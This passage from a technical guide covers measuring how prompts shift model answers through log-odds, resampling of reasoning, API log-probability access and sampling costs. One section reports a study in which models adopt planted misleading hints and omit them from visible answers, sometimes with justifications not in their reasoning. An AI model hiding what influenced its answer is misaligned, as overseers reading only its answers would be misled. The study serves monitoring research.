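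The chance of an answer therefore depends on which reasoning the model writes. For a prompt $x$ and a reasoning text $r$,

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, r)$$

where the sum covers every reasoning text the model could write. If each text settles the answer, the last factor is always close to 0 or 1, and a change of prompt acts mainly through $P(r \mid x)$.

Suppose 90% of a model's reasoning texts lead to "French" under one prompt and 60% under another, with the rest leading to "English". In a single reply that ends in "French", that token may have a probability of 99.9% under either prompt. Over many replies, though, the log-odds of "French" over "English" fall from 2.20 under the first prompt to 0.41 under the second, a shift of 1.79 nats.

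The experimenter should average the probabilities across reasoning texts before converting to log-odds. If 60 reasoning texts give log-odds of 7 nats for "French" and 40 give −7, the average of the log-odds is 1.4 nats, but the model answers "French" 60% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.41 nats.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how strongly a stated answer controls the final one by giving models correct worked solutions to GSM8K problems and changing only the last line to state a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B, a 2024 model, got 99% right with the correct last line and 0% with a strongly worded wrong one. In a separate run with an ordinary wrong line, it got 41%. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a line before the question, accuracy was 94%, so the model mostly followed the wrong answer when it came last.

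The larger Qwen 2.5-32B still got 94% right with an ordinary wrong line at the end, which suggests it relied more on the working. In a normal reply, the working and the last line agree, so the final token will usually have a probability near 1 in either model.

### Switching reasoning off, cutting it short or resampling it

With reasoning switched off, the experimenter can read the divergence token as before. This shows which answer the prompt favours when the model can't work through the problem first, which may differ from the answer users get with reasoning on. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* says that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 default to a reasoning setting of "none". It recommends encouraging the model to "think" or outline its steps in this setting, but that advice doesn't suit this measurement because it would put the reasoning back into the reply.

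Another option is to cut the reasoning at a chosen point, add a fixed prefix such as "The answer is", and read the probabilities there. This shows which answer the model would give if it had to stop at that point. Garcia did this with 200 GSM8K problems, recording whether the answer was right:

| Where Garcia cut the reasoning | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
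| After step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| After step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| After step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| After step 4 | 24% | 16% |
| Complete reasoning | 56% | 49% |

Of the problems each model eventually solved, the 3B model already had the right answer after one step in 3.5%, and the 7B model in 4.1%. Garcia concludes that the models rarely commit to an answer early. Each percentage represents only about four problems, and the upper bounds of the 95% intervals are 8.8% and 10.0%.

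Garcia recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, so the test would miss a rise in the correct number's probability that was too small to make it the top answer. The log-odds at each cut would show that rise. The test would also miss cases where the model settled early on a wrong number. The result may apply only to arithmetic, where the model has to calculate the answer, and a model might settle much sooner on an answer it can recall, such as the official language of France.

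The experimenter can instead let the model continue from the same point many times and count the final answers. This estimates how likely each final answer is given the text so far, including what the model can still work out. Forcing an answer at that point shows only what the model can answer immediately. In Garcia's experiment, the 3B model got 14% right when it had to answer after step 2 and 56% right when it finished its reasoning.

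Resampling 20 continuations from each of 50 points in a single reasoning text takes 1,000 replies, and each share near 50% still has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Starting with a few widely spaced points and adding more where the share changes takes fewer replies.

Comparing prompts raises a further difficulty, because each prompt produces different reasoning. One solution is to exchange the reasoning between prompts, cutting it before it names an answer. These are invented log-odds of "French" over "English":

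| | Reasoning written without the false fact | Reasoning written with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the false fact | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Prompt with the false fact | 6.0 | −2.0 |

Adding the false statement to the prompt while keeping the reasoning the same shifts the log-odds by 1.0 nat toward "English". Changing only the reasoning shifts them by 6.5 nats. Changing both shifts them by 9.0 nats, so the remaining 1.5 nats come from combining the two changes. In this example, most of the effect passes through the written reasoning, and a measurement with reasoning switched off could miss it. As in the crossed design, the prompt without the false statement should contain an unrelated passage in its place.

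### Influences that the visible answer leaves out

A reader might hope to skip these measurements and simply check whether a reply mentions the supplied information. Young studied how often the reasoning and the visible answer differ in this respect. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with misleading hints such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Young then searched for words related to the hint in the 10,506 replies that gave the hinted answer instead of the correct one:

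| Where the words appeared | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

The share of influenced cases in which the model mentioned the influence only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young argues that monitoring only the visible answers would miss more than half of the influenced cases.

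Some of this gap is unsurprising, because many visible answers were a single letter and so couldn't mention the hint. The search words also included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint. But brevity doesn't explain the whole gap, because in some longer answers the model justified the hinted option with an argument that had not appeared in its reasoning.

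The search can't show how much a hint changed the answer. By Young's definition, a reply counts as influenced if it gives the hinted wrong answer, even if the model would have chosen that answer anyway. In 11.8% of the replies, neither text contained any of the search words. To measure the influence, an experimenter still has to compare the model's answers with and without the hint.

### Following tokens through a long reply

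*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended Knowledge Token Capturing from short answers to a model's full written reasoning. The algorithm runs each question with and without the supplied text. At every position, it records the most probable tokens, their probabilities and the model's internal values. Tokens that appear in the supplied text count as contextual, and tokens that the model favours in the run without the text stand in for parametric knowledge.

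Long and colleagues used this to examine models from 2024 or earlier that they had trained to copy more from supplied text. They concluded that the training mainly changed the models' confidence in the knowledge stored in their parameters, and that their internal representation of the supplied text stayed similar.

The method describes how a whole reply draws on the two sources, which is broader than the choice between two answers. Its categories are also rough. "France" would appear in a passage about the country's official language and in almost any answer to the question, so its presence doesn't show that the model used the passage. The text of the two runs also soon differs, so their scores at a given position aren't directly comparable. The recorded tokens are most useful for finding where each of two competing answers first appears in the reasoning. The experimenter can then measure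 the log-odds at that point, with identical text before it.

### Which models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token in its vocabulary. With a model that runs on a provider's servers, experimenters see only what the provider's API returns, which is often less for newer models.

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists token log-probabilities and the temperature setting as unsupported for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It gives "low" as the replacement for the "none" and "minimal" reasoning levels. An experimenter using these models therefore can't read the answer token's probability and has no setting that turns reasoning off.

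Some earlier OpenAI models return probabilities when reasoning is off, but not always reliably. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got five alternatives per position from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 could return 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for 20 alternatives from GPT-4.1 nano, a 2025 model that doesn't reason first.

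Access to log-probabilities also varies among Google's models. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (July 2025) describes how to request log-probabilities for 1 to 20 alternative tokens per position on Vertex AI, the company's cloud service. The forum user J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither of those models returned log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

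Forum posts show what worked for particular users on particular days, but they don't establish a provider's policy. Before designing an experiment, it helps to send a test request to the exact model and interface, with the settings the experiment will use, and to record the date.

### When one answer is missing from the list

A list of the most probable tokens gives exact log-odds only if it contains both divergence tokens. If one is missing, the list still limits its probability. Suppose the list has $K$ tokens, the last of which has probability $p_K$, and the probabilities add up to $M$. A missing token can't be more probable than the last listed one, and it can't exceed the probability left over, so

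$$p_{\text{missing}} \le \min(p_K,\ 1-M)$$

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with and without supplied text, using a server that returned the top 100 tokens. Those tokens had 97% of the probability on average. If a list has exactly that total, a missing token can have at most 0.97%, because it can't be more probable than the least probable of the 100 listed tokens. The 100th token is usually far less probable than that, so the limit is usually much lower. The leftover probability alone would only limit a missing token to 3%.

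Suppose "French" has a probability of 90%, the 100th and last listed token has 0.005%, and "English" is not listed. The log-odds of "French" over "English" are then at least ln(0.90/0.00005), or 9.80 nats. If "English" is listed under a second prompt and the log-odds there are 3.00, the shift toward "English" is at least 6.80 nats. If "English" is missing under both prompts, the limits don't determine the size or direction of the shift. When several spellings of an answer are missing, each could have a probability of up to $p_K$, the probability of the last listed token. The limit for their sum is therefore $p_K$ times the number of missing spellings, capped at $1-M$, the total probability of all unlisted tokens.

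Pham and Tran treated all the unlisted tokens as one group when they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They note that this gives a lower bound on the true divergence. For example, if the unlisted tokens had 3% of the probability under each of two prompts, but it all went to "English" under one and "Spanish" under the other, the calculation would miss that difference. The divergence also has no direction, so it can't show which of two answers gained probability.

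Programs can mishandle missing tokens as well. According to AG2's *TopLogprob* documentation of OpenAI's response format, a token outside the top 20 can receive a placeholder log-probability of −9999.0. If a program treated this value as a measurement, one such case among 100 questions would shift the average log-odds by about 100 nats. Google Cloud warns that the list of top candidates may omit the token the model chose, so a program should read that token's probability from the separate field for the chosen token.

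### What sampling costs

Where the API returns no probabilities, the experimenter can estimate them by sampling replies, as in the earlier tests of behaviour. If an answer has probability $p$, the number of replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

One appearance may be enough if the API returns the chosen token's probability, because that gives the exact value for a rare answer as soon as the model writes it. This works only when the text before the answer is the same each time. Otherwise the experimenter has to estimate the log-odds by counting. If $a$ replies give one answer and $b$ give the other, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly

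$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}$$

The rarer answer dominates this error. If every reply gives one of the two answers, the approximate costs are:

| Share of the rarer answer | Replies for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Replies to estimate the log-odds within 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 60 |
| 10% | 30 | 170 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,550 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,400 |

Detecting a shift requires sampling replies under both prompts. A rise from 50% to 67% is a shift of about 0.7 nats, and an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 130 replies per prompt. A rise from 1% to 2% is also about 0.7 nats but requires about 2,300 replies per prompt, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% requires about 23,500.

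Reasoning multiplies the number of tokens each reply uses. In Young's study, the median reasoning text ranged from about 4,300 to 4,800 tokens, depending on the category of reply. At 4,500 tokens each, 3,000 replies would use 13.5 million tokens for one question under one prompt.

Some large shifts are still hard to detect by sampling replies. Suppose the rival answer goes from 12 nats behind to 8. This multiplies its odds by about 55, but its probability is still only 0.03%. With 1,000 replies under each prompt, there is a 71% chance that the rival answer never appears under either one.

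Sampling can also detect a shift but badly understate its size. In the old Llama 2 example, "Australia" went from 13.657 nats behind "Europe" to 4.636 behind. With 3,000 replies under each prompt, "Australia" would probably appear about 29 times after the change and never before it. Its absence before the change shows only that its probability was below about 0.1%, so it was at least 6.9 nats behind. The counts would therefore support a shift of at least about 2.3 nats, when the actual shift was 9.021.

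Requiring the model to choose from a fixed list makes its answers easier to count, but it also changes the prompt. If the API allows only "French" and "English", the pair mass is always 100%, so researchers can't tell from it whether the model would otherwise have refused or given a third answer. A format such as JSON, which encloses text in quotation marks, also changes the characters just before the answer, so the answer may begin with a different token. The API may also stop returning probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that both models returned an empty list of log-probabilities when the request required a JSON format. If a format is necessary, it should be the same in every prompting condition, and the results apply to that format.
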